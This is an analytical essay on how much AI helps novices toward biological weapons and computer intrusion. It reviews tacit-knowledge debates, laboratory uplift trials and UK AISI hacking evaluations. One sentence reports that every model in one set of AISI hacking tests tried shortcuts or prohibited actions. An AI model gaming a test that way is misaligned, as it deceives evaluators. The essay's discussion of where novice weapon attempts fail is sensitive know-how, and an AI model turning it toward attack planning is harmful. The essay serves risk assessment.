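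In 1995 the cult's members released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway and killed 14 people. The same organisation, with the same money, had failed with biological weapons, which fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that living material makes the work harder. But this is only one case, and the two efforts may have differed in other ways.

Of the three kinds of tacit knowledge, AI seems best able to teach expert judgement. OpenAI's o3, which met the forecasters' condition so early, outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the written troubleshooting test. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, whose team introduced the test, said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people may call such knowledge tacit because they cannot keep so many separate facts in mind without years of experience. If so, much of this knowledge is scattered across written sources, and a model that has read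 enough of them can collect it.

A beginner still has to know what to tell the model. Biologists sometimes say their cells look happy but struggle to explain to a newcomer what they are seeing. A beginner who cannot spot a problem will not ask about it, and may not know enough biology to notice when the answer is wrong. Cameras may help. Olvera writes that AI systems can give live video feedback on laboratory handling. In an interview from about the start of 2024, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubted that a technology could capture such cues without a person involved at some point.

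Advice helps less with physical skill. A model can describe a movement and perhaps correct it, but the person still has to practise unless a machine does the handling. How much a model could help with team knowledge is harder to assess. A model has no text to learn from if nobody wrote down what the team knew. But a model that did the work of several specialists would let a programme manage with a smaller team, which would have less knowledge to share and coordinate.

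### Organisation, secrecy and premises

Secrecy makes it harder to build skill, because scientists learn from colleagues and a secret programme restricts who may talk to whom. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, found that organisational problems held back small programmes such as South Africa's and Aum Shinrikyo's just as they did larger ones, and that secrecy made these problems worse. Leaders of secret programmes also tend to appoint people they trust over people who know the subject. In Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, Iraq replaced competent scientists with loyal ones, and a dentist headed one of South Africa's facilities.

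Fear of discovery can set a weapons programme back even when nobody is caught. Eden and colleagues report that Aum Shinrikyo lost know-how when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security. Programmes that feared an inspection or a police raid have paused work, moved equipment and perhaps destroyed records.

Poor organisation also hurt the two largest programmes. Eden and colleagues describe an American programme that was poorly coordinated, repeatedly reorganised and given low priority. In the Soviet programme, rigid planning, shortages and secrecy led staff to focus on following approved procedures and even to fake results. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley judges that the United States and the Soviet Union were the only states that succeeded in making biological weapons, and that even their success was limited.

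Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviewer objected that if bad management explains much of this record, the barrier could vanish as soon as a competent manager took over. She replied that the bad appointments were partly a result of secrecy, because a programme that fears defectors has to put loyalty first, and that all of these groups began without enough expertise. This is a good reason to expect most secret programmes, though not all, to be badly run.

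States still face fewer of these barriers than lone actors do. A state can pay for a reactor, give its scientists ten years to learn and sometimes get help from abroad. It may have to hide the work from foreign inspectors, but not from its own police. A lone actor doesn't have the problem of colleagues who cannot talk to one another, but has no colleagues to help and must also find somewhere to work. A lone actor therefore has more gaps for AI to fill, and AI cannot fill all of them.

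The number of people who already have both the skill and the access is very uncertain. Olvera asked two experts to estimate how many Americans could misuse the genome of a virus. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and up to three times as many including the private sector. Michael Montague, whose threat model emphasised the hardest step, estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how difficult one step is and whether anyone would notice unauthorised work.

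If Montague's figures are right, access could limit the effect of AI. He thought that about 1,000 people in universities had suitable access, but that few of them had all the necessary skill. A model that taught the missing skill perfectly to everyone would raise the number of capable people from between 40 and 70 to about 1,000 at most, an increase of 14 to 25 times. To raise it further, AI would have to give more people access to laboratories, which a chatbot cannot do but an automated laboratory might.

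### Motive and ability

Few of the people who could carry out a biological attack want to. Transformer reports that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year. But Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. The deadliest in modern American history, a series of contaminated letters in 2001, killed five people.

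In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests that motive and ability may be negatively correlated. Someone with the skill to release a plague has probably spent years in training and has a promising career to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the discipline or skill. AI could break this pattern by giving the loner the abilities of a trained virologist. Amodei compares this to technical support, with a model guiding an average person for weeks or months through work that would otherwise go wrong.

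Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested substantial uplift in several relevant areas, perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success. He believed that models without safeguards were approaching the point where they could help someone with a science or engineering degree outside biology through the whole process.

How much this would matter depends on who gains the ability. Suppose that 100,000 people can now carry out an attack and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. That averages one attempt every ten years. AI then gives another million people the same ability. If the newcomers are a fifth as likely to try, as Righetti assumed of science and engineering graduates with AI help, the number of attempts triples. If they are ten times as likely to try, as one might expect if ability and motive are negatively correlated, attempts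 rise about a hundredfold.

Righetti and Amodei may be describing different groups. In Righetti's model, few graduates attempt a biological attack, partly because they have little chance of success. Amodei is thinking of people who already want to kill and would use whatever means they could manage. Biological weapons have never been easy to make, so data on past attempts cannot show how this second group would behave if that changed.

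The objection Amodei finds most persuasive is that people may not use AI's help with biological weapons even if it works. Most disturbed individuals may lack the patience for a project that takes months, and biological weapons may infect the attacker and don't suit the military fantasies that attract many violent people. He considers this "very flimsy protection", because motives change, some ideologically driven terrorists do plan for years, and even a very rare motive needs to occur only once. He would still bet against attacks beginning as soon as they become widely possible.

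Olvera's interviews suggest a broader reason why attacks are rare: biological weapons serve most purposes badly. An attacker cannot time or aim a spreading virus, and can usually achieve more with a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack. AI makes those alternatives easier too, so it may barely change which weapon an attacker prefers. None of this would deter someone who wants to kill as many people as possible.

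AI could also affect motives. Sundaram suggests that people might use it to spread the idea that biological weapons are useful or necessary, which could erode the norm against them.

Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to the publication Transformer worried more about skilled actors than about novices. A disgruntled virologist already has the training and perhaps a laboratory, so a little help may be enough, while the loner Dario Amodei describes needs help with almost everything.

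### The dispute over de-skilling

People had much the same argument about earlier technologies. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that since the 1980s commentators have expected one innovation after another to have a "de-skilling" effect, letting untrained people do what used to require experts. In *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014) examined this belief about synthetic biology, a field that aims to make organisms easier to engineer. They found that six influential policy reports never used the term "tacit knowledge". They argued that the concept was inconvenient both for promoters of the field, who claimed to be removing the need for craft skill, and for organisations that managed the field's security risks.

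Revill and Jefferson (2014) accepted that information technology had partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge, but warned that people who ignored the rest would misjudge the threat.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that new tools solve some problems and create others, which take expertise to recognise and fix. She points out that ten years after people predicted that gene editing would transform biological weapons, scientists were still learning how it worked. This is a reason to distrust similar predictions about AI. But unlike a gene-editing kit, a language model can answer questions about why an experiment failed, so the comparison may understate what is new about AI.

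Brent and McKelvey want assessors to stop presuming that tacit knowledge is a barrier. They divide it into separate capabilities and argue that a model could give guidance on each in words. Their main historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist, who had no scientific training but taught himself difficult chemistry from the internet and built a bomb. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, his notes describe choosing between alternatives and repeatedly solving unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey consider this work more complex than the laboratory handling of animal viruses. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about a virology task and judged the guidance accurate. Harvard's Belfer Center likewise holds that language models can substitute for know-how that once took decades to acquire.

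The Breivik case shows that a determined person can learn a great deal alone. But he worked with chemicals, and Aum Shinrikyo's record suggests that success in chemistry does not reliably predict success in biology. Breivik also worked without AI, so his case is better evidence that experts had overestimated the skill barrier than that models have lowered it. Accurate instructions are only part of what is needed, and we cannot tell from reading the conversations with the three models whether a beginner could follow the instructions in them.

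Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that users without enough knowledge cannot judge whether guidance is right, and that even perfect guidance doesn't give them practical skill or adapt the work to local conditions. She adds that producing an organism is only an early stage of making a weapon, and that later stages need different expertise. In her view, the other side has made the problem look easier by defining tacit knowledge as tips that can be put into words.

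Jia and colleagues think both sides lump together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate how long a newcomer needs to learn each skill, drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
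| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only foundational laboratory skills, so a lack of experience offers little protection. To show that these skills are widespread, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter an annual competition to engineer organisms. However, most of these people had teachers, equipment and colleagues when they learned. The figures show that basic skills are easy to learn with that support, which a person working in secret would not have. The estimate of weeks without supervision is more relevant, but it rests on the authors' experience.

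Jia and colleagues disagree with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley partly about what the attacker is trying to make. She studies weapons of the kind states developed, which have to pass through every stage from production to delivery, while they consider the simplest path to a harmful result. In the step model, her attackers face a longer chain, so both could be right about the chance of success at each step and still reach opposite conclusions about the danger.

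If people can learn basic skills in only weeks without AI, then AI can do little to help them learn. Biological risk would be higher than many people assume, but this part of it would depend only weakly on AI capability. The scarcity of attacks would then be due more to motive and access than to skill.

The other end of the table matters more for coupling. People take years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures, and o3 outperformed most experts on a written test of a similar skill. A model cannot perform manual skills such as steady handling for someone, but Jia and colleagues think people can learn these quickly. A beginner could in principle combine a few weeks of practice with a model's judgement and avoid most of the years of training. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that manual skill and judgement are not so easily separated, because a beginner needs some of the expert's judgement to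 notice what has gone wrong and describe it to the model. Written tests do not measure this ability, whereas the 2025 trial put beginners in a real laboratory and left them to notice problems for themselves.

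## Laboratory trials of AI help for beginners

AI helps beginners a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave hard problems relevant to biosecurity to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Most of the researchers were at the data company Scale AI or at SecureBio. The problems came from eight benchmarks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between AI and the internet alone. The other 47 could program, and most of them did one long task with or without AI. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

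The figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. With the same 5% starting point, the interval corresponds to an accuracy of about 12% to 27%.

On the virology troubleshooting test that o3 did well on, beginners with AI scored 28%, compared with 5% for beginners without it and 22% for experts. Beginners with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

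The models often did better alone than beginners did with their help. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% by itself, while beginners who could consult several models scored 25%. Zhang and colleagues think that people may have trusted the models too little, since those who deferred to them more tended to score higher. More trust may not help in a laboratory, where following a wrong answer can waste weeks. Participants were also overconfident. When those with AI said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time.

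AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, where the internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Everyone had received the key paper in advance, so the internet group didn't have to search for it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed AI's advantage, although an omission in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the scores. If they are right, AI helped on the other tasks partly by finding the right source. Participants did all of this work on computers, and Zhang and colleagues call its relevance to a physical laboratory an urgent open question.

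### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, a research nonprofit called Active Site ran the largest public trial on that question. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people, mostly undergraduates, tried to learn laboratory work on their own. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant skills. Righetti, whose model of epidemic risk appeared earlier, was one of the paper's two senior authors.

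An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the programs that screen for dangerous content (safety classifiers) switched off. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, and blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask an outside expert. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

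The trial ran from late June to late August, in 39 four-hour sessions totaling 156 hours, or about four working weeks. Participants attempted five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. The researchers treated the middle three as a core sequence because together they resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

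The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to work out a method, learn the equipment and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

The nonprofit's plain-language account, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the success rates for each task.

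| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five without it. If AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well by chance about three times in four (P = 0.759).

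AI showed the clearest sign of a benefit in keeping cells alive. The AI group succeeded at this about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059), but was significant among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions (80% against 63%). The significant result should be treated with some caution because Hong and colleagues did not adjust for making several such comparisons.

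The AI group also got further through the tasks it didn't finish. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. These 21 results are not independent, because a person who gets started on a task can add to the count at several later steps. Still, the pattern held in all four tasks, and the estimated probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96% for each task.

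Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit on the average task is therefore more likely than not, but a large one is unlikely.

### Why so few completions leave the result open

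With only nine completions among 153 people, one or two participants succeeding by luck could change which group did better. On their own, the completion rates are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The researchers chose the size of the trial on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core sequence, but far fewer people did. At the completion rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have meant nine or ten finishers in the AI group.

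A smaller gain is even harder to detect. If the true effect on the core sequence were a 1.4-fold increase from the internet group's 6.6%, researchers would need about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, by a standard calculation.

The results also support one of the complications in the step model, that people who succeed at one step tend to succeed at others. In the internet group, 18% assembled the DNA and 12% produced the virus. If the two outcomes had been unrelated, only about 2% would have managed both, but 6.6% completed both and the cell task as well. A small number of able or persistent people therefore account for most of the completions, and the result depends heavily on how many of them happened to be assigned to each group.

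The low success rates surprised people who knew the field. Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to predict the results, and the median forecast was that 27% of beginners would finish with AI and 12% without. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 40% and 30%. They seem to have overestimated beginners in general as well as AI. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, came closest with 16% and 8%.

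Hong and colleagues had also expected that keeping cells alive would be hard, because people usually learn it from a mentor and have to judge by eye whether the cells are healthy. But more than half of the internet group succeeded. This fits Jia and colleagues' estimate that people can learn basic manual skills within weeks without supervision, at least when somebody else provides the laboratory.

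Active Site provided the laboratory, equipment and materials, so the trial measured the skill barrier and left out most of the problems of supply and secrecy. Participants also did the tasks as separate exercises, some of which the researchers had simplified. These conditions made the trial easier than a real attempt, but it was harder in other ways, since a determined person could study in the evenings, ask other people for help and continue for longer than eight weeks.

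A smaller study had a result in the same direction but provides only weak statistical evidence. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to do a common three-day biology task. Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, as did one of the five without it. A gap at least that large in AI's favour would arise by chance about one time in four. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, so the success rates do not show what beginners can do alone.

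Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos learned more from watching the volunteers. In early versions of the study, volunteers used a model that could see and talk, and it often told them to press a red button on machines that had none. The later model stopped doing this but gave such long answers that people lost time reading them. The team concluded that studies like theirs should focus on how AI helps or hinders people, because trials will rarely be large enough to determine how much it does so.

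### Where the plans went wrong

Active Site participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% uploaded images for the models to examine. People who used the models more did no better at keeping cells alive. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

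Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why strong scores on written tests did not carry over to the laboratory. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer. Beginners may also need more than four hours of training to get the best out of a model. Some other commentators took the result as proof that tacit knowledge is a real barrier, while others attributed it to the limits of 2025 models.

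Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found evidence for the second view in one of the core tasks. They and their colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND checked participants' conversations with the models against the laboratory notebooks. The task began with a choice that people could make at a desk, before any laboratory work, and a wrong choice made success impossible.

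The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task, so it looked as if the other 44 had a workable plan but lacked the skill to carry it out. But many of them had requested several items at once, only some of which were right, and the notebooks showed that a good number then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recounted using what each person did in their last attempt.

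| AI group, one core task | People | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Made the right choice at the desk | 33 | 55% |
| Also chose a workable method | 29 | 88% |
| Completed the task | 12 | 41% |

On the original count, 12 of 56 people with the right materials (21%) succeeded at the bench, compared with 12 of 29 (41%) on the new count. Of the 48 people who requested materials but did not finish, 31 were following a plan that could not have worked no matter how skilled they were.

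The models were partly responsible, since they often gave incorrect advice at this point. Hong and colleagues had similarly noticed that the AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones. But the new count covers only the AI group, so it does not show whether people without AI used the wrong materials less often.

A better model could fix this kind of mistake. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded at the bench, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. The other 35 would still have failed, and an even better plan would not have helped them. Hands-on work would then be the limit, as in the step model when every digital step is certain to succeed.

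This calculation assumes that the 31 people with unworkable plans were as skilled at lab work as the 29 with workable ones. They may well have been less skilled, because people in the trial who did well at one thing tended to do well at others. If they were half as likely to succeed at the bench, the total would be about 18 instead of 25. The total could also be higher, because 17 members of the AI group never requested any materials. If a better model had also got all of them started, and they had succeeded at the same 41% rate, the total would rise to about 32.

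The 41% might also rise if a model could identify what went wrong in a failed attempt. Hands-on work would then hold people back less than the calculation implies.

Even if twice as many people in the AI group had completed this task, the effect would have been hard to see in the trial's main result. A third of those who completed it in the AI group also completed the whole core sequence. If that proportion had held, about eight people with AI would have finished the sequence instead of four. The difference from the internet group, where five finished, would still not have been statistically significant.

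Rodriguez and colleagues report that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes the team found, and that these models cope much better with poorly written prompts. The improvement with prompts may matter as much as the reduction in mistakes, because it partly addresses Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection that beginners struggle to describe a problem to a model.

### Measuring how uplift changes

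A trial like this compares people who have one generation of models with people who have none, so it cannot show how uplift changes as models improve. A 1.4-fold gain in 2025 could be early in a steep rise, or close to the most that written advice can do for a beginner. The reanalysis suggests that uplift on one task could have risen substantially before hands-on lab work limited it.

By early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of beginners using that year's models. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as something for the future. The 2025 trial's data cannot fill the gap. Its AI group gained access to newer models in the last few weeks, but everyone gained it at once while also becoming more experienced, so the effect of the newer models cannot be separated from that of experience.

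After learning the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat. A repeat of the same size could not confirm or refute this forecast, because the difference between 5% and 7% in a group of 77 is about one person. It would probably detect a much larger effect. In reflections on the trial published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, one organiser gave a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a result whose policy implications would now be easier to interpret.

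Trials are also slow compared with model releases. The METR essay notes that developers launched four frontier models while the trial was running. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, whereas the trial took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run. The essay therefore proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether people are still correctly interpreting the results of the quicker benchmark tests used for each release.

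This arrangement depends on being able to correct a mistake. A company that keeps control of a model can strengthen the safeguards if a later trial shows the model is more dangerous than expected, but it cannot do so once it has published the model for anyone to download. The essay also urges companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to develop.

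Money is less of an obstacle to such trials than the shortage of people who can run them well. The trial cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with estimates of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model for participants to use is fairly cheap.

Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning some beginners to an older model and others to a newer one, in the same laboratory and the same weeks. The difference between the groups would measure how much the improvement in models had helped. Comparing a trial from 2025 with one from 2027 would be less reliable, since the public may have become better at using AI in the meantime. Even this design would need many more participants than the 2025 trial to detect a modest change in completions. Detecting a change in success at single tasks or in progress through the steps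 would require fewer.

So far, researchers have tested 2026 models on laboratory problems mainly through computer-based tasks. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the scientists had to choose what to do next. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The criteria are based on what each laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different choice that would have worked equally well.

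OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. Older benchmarks mostly used charts and images that scientists had selected for publication, whereas ordinary laboratory work produces failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. Such raw data is closer to what a beginner would show a model. But as the 2025 trial showed, a model's score on such a test may not reliably predict what a beginner achieves with its help.

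### People who already have experience

Both laboratory studies recruited beginners. No published trial has measured how much AI helps experienced people in the lab, even though most of Transformer's experts worried more about this group.

AI might help trained biologists more than it helps beginners, or less. A trained biologist would probably not have made the wrong choice that stopped so many beginners, so AI could not help by correcting it. But an expert can recognise bad advice and ask better questions. Reilly and colleagues found that a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that an agent had the knowledge it needed to choose the right experiment. Experts could often supply such a hint, unlike beginners. Chan and colleagues add that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to cover the parts of a project they were never trained in. These experts already know how to work at a bench,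 so they may have the most to gain from better advice.

Evidence from ordinary research suggests that AI's benefits in the laboratory are still limited. A 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covered in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory than elsewhere. This evidence concerns how fast scientists work, not whether AI lets someone complete an experiment they otherwise could not. AI may save a scientist little time on routine work and still help them get past a problem that would have ended the project.

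A trial could separate these effects, but METR expects trials with experts to be substantially harder to run. Teams of experts are harder to recruit than students. Researchers can check whether a beginner has completed a standard procedure, but they have no equally clear measure of success for work nobody has done before. Research with experts could also produce dangerous results, so it would need closer oversight. The METR essay recommends starting pilot studies now, since the methods will take several attempts to get right.

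## Computer intrusion

A 2025 experiment on hacking had much the same result as the laboratory trial. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes how RAND gave people practice hacking challenges, eight hours to work on them and the best chatbots of August 2025. Almost everyone failed the harder challenges, including people with some background in cybersecurity, and the chatbots did not improve performance by a statistically significant amount. In 2026 the researchers gave the same challenges to AI agents, which run software themselves instead of advising a person. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking.

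The lack of uplift in the 2025 laboratory trial is therefore weaker evidence for a physical barrier than it seems, because beginners with chatbots also failed at entirely digital work. The two fields differed more within a year, when a model could take over the hacking from a person but a beginner in a laboratory still had to do the work by hand.

### What an intruder does

An intruder chooses a target, learns what computers and software it uses, and looks for a weakness that will let them in. Once inside, they work out how the network is arranged, gain wider access and move towards whatever they came for, which they then copy, alter or lock. They try to avoid notice throughout.

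Computer intrusion is mostly reading, coding and planning. The intruder reads documentation and other people's programs, writes and corrects short programs, and keeps track of a plan that may run for days. Finding a fault in a large, unfamiliar program takes the same abilities, so a company that improves its model for software developers will probably improve it for intruders too.

### How fast the skill is growing

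The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains how it measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. In each task, a model must find and use a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need, and estimates time horizons from these lengths and each model's success rates. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 16 minutes.

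In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. METR's data on general software tasks implied a doubling time of 4.2 months over about the same period. At these rates, task length grows about sixfold a year in hacking and sevenfold in software.

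If software skill is used as a proxy for general capability, hacking skill grew about 0.9 times as fast as general capability on the logarithmic scale used earlier for coupling. This figure reflects success at separate tasks, not the overall risk from intrusion. Because both skills grew steadily, they would also look linked even if their growth had different causes.

The measure has several weaknesses:

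- AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.
- Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12.
- AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. This keeps results comparable over time but understates what models can do.
- The trend rests on a small number of models, although leaving out any one of them moved the doubling time only between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

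The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one set of AISI's hacking tests tried shortcuts or actions that the rules prohibited. A real intruder would not have to follow those rules, but a shortcut that exists only in the test environment would not help them elsewhere.

The next two models exceeded the trend. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's software data shortened the doubling time only slightly, from 4.2 to 4.0 months. Hacking ability may therefore have improved faster than software ability in that generation, but both models were near the limit of what AISI's tasks could measure.

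### A by-product of general progress?

GPT-5.5, built by a different company, matched Mythos Preview within weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. It also reports that AISI saw a broader trend in which models get better at hacking as their autonomy, reasoning and coding improve, without developers training them for it.

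Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's suggestion that, if hacking skill is a by-product of those gains, further increases could follow quickly. Similar results from two companies fit this idea, but they would also fit the "contingent" world described earlier if both companies had invested heavily in coding and hacking happened to need the same skill.

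Hacking skill would be closely tied to other skills in either case. If the tie is contingent, a developer could in principle hold hacking back by improving other skills first, but few would want to, because that would also delay progress in software work, which is among the most valuable things their models do.

Separate studies have found similar growth rates. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, used METR's method and found a doubling time of about five months across five benchmarks. The best models then had a horizon of six minutes at 50% reliability. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, later tested models on 291 tasks with help from ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the best models had reached a horizon of about three hours by early 2026.

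| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | Hacking | 50% | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | Hacking | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | Hacking | 50% | 5.7 months |
| METR, since late 2024 | Software | 80% | 4.2 months |

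These groups used different tasks, limits and success rates, so the differences between 4.7, 5 and 5.7 months mean little. All the estimates for recent models are in months, and both groups that revisited the question found that growth had sped up.

### Attacks on simulated networks

An intruder has to complete dozens of steps in sequence, which tests of single skills don't measure. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One imitates a company with about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete. A smaller one imitates an industrial control system and takes seven steps.

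*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on these ranges. With a limit of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. The best single run, which had a higher token limit, completed 22 of the 32 steps. The later steps were harder, so those 22 represented only about six of the 14 hours that the researchers thought an expert would need for all 32. Such estimates are rough, and AISI has since put the total at 20 hours.

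Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the company network, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A later version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also finished the industrial network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six on the company network could easily be luck, since a gap at least that large in the later version's favour would arise by chance nearly one time in five. The first completion of the industrial network is better evidence of progress.

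AISI's simulations left out much of what makes a real intrusion difficult. Mythos Preview started with access to the network, which in the step model sets the chance of success at the first step to 1. Nobody was watching for intruders, and Mythos Preview was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm, so it had no chance of being caught at any later step. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

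A newer result removes one doubt about these tests, that the testers had planted the weaknesses for models to find. On 1 December 2026, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two models had solved AISI's hardest range, which contained no planted flaw. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". Three months earlier, OpenAI had judged that its own model, Astra, had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and at first limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

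### What more computation buys

A user can make the same model better at hacking by letting it work for longer. The model can spend the extra computation on one long attempt, in which it tests ideas and corrects its mistakes, or on several fresh attempts. AISI notes that until recently the extra computation rarely helped, because models lost track of what they had done and could not recover from failures. Newer models are much better at keeping track and recovering.

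In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' 80% horizon from roughly two hours to 14. The trend over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. Lyptus Research similarly found that one model's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its limit went from two million to ten million tokens. Doubling times therefore depend on the token limit as well as the models, and the limit used for the 4.7-month figure probably made progress look slower than it was.

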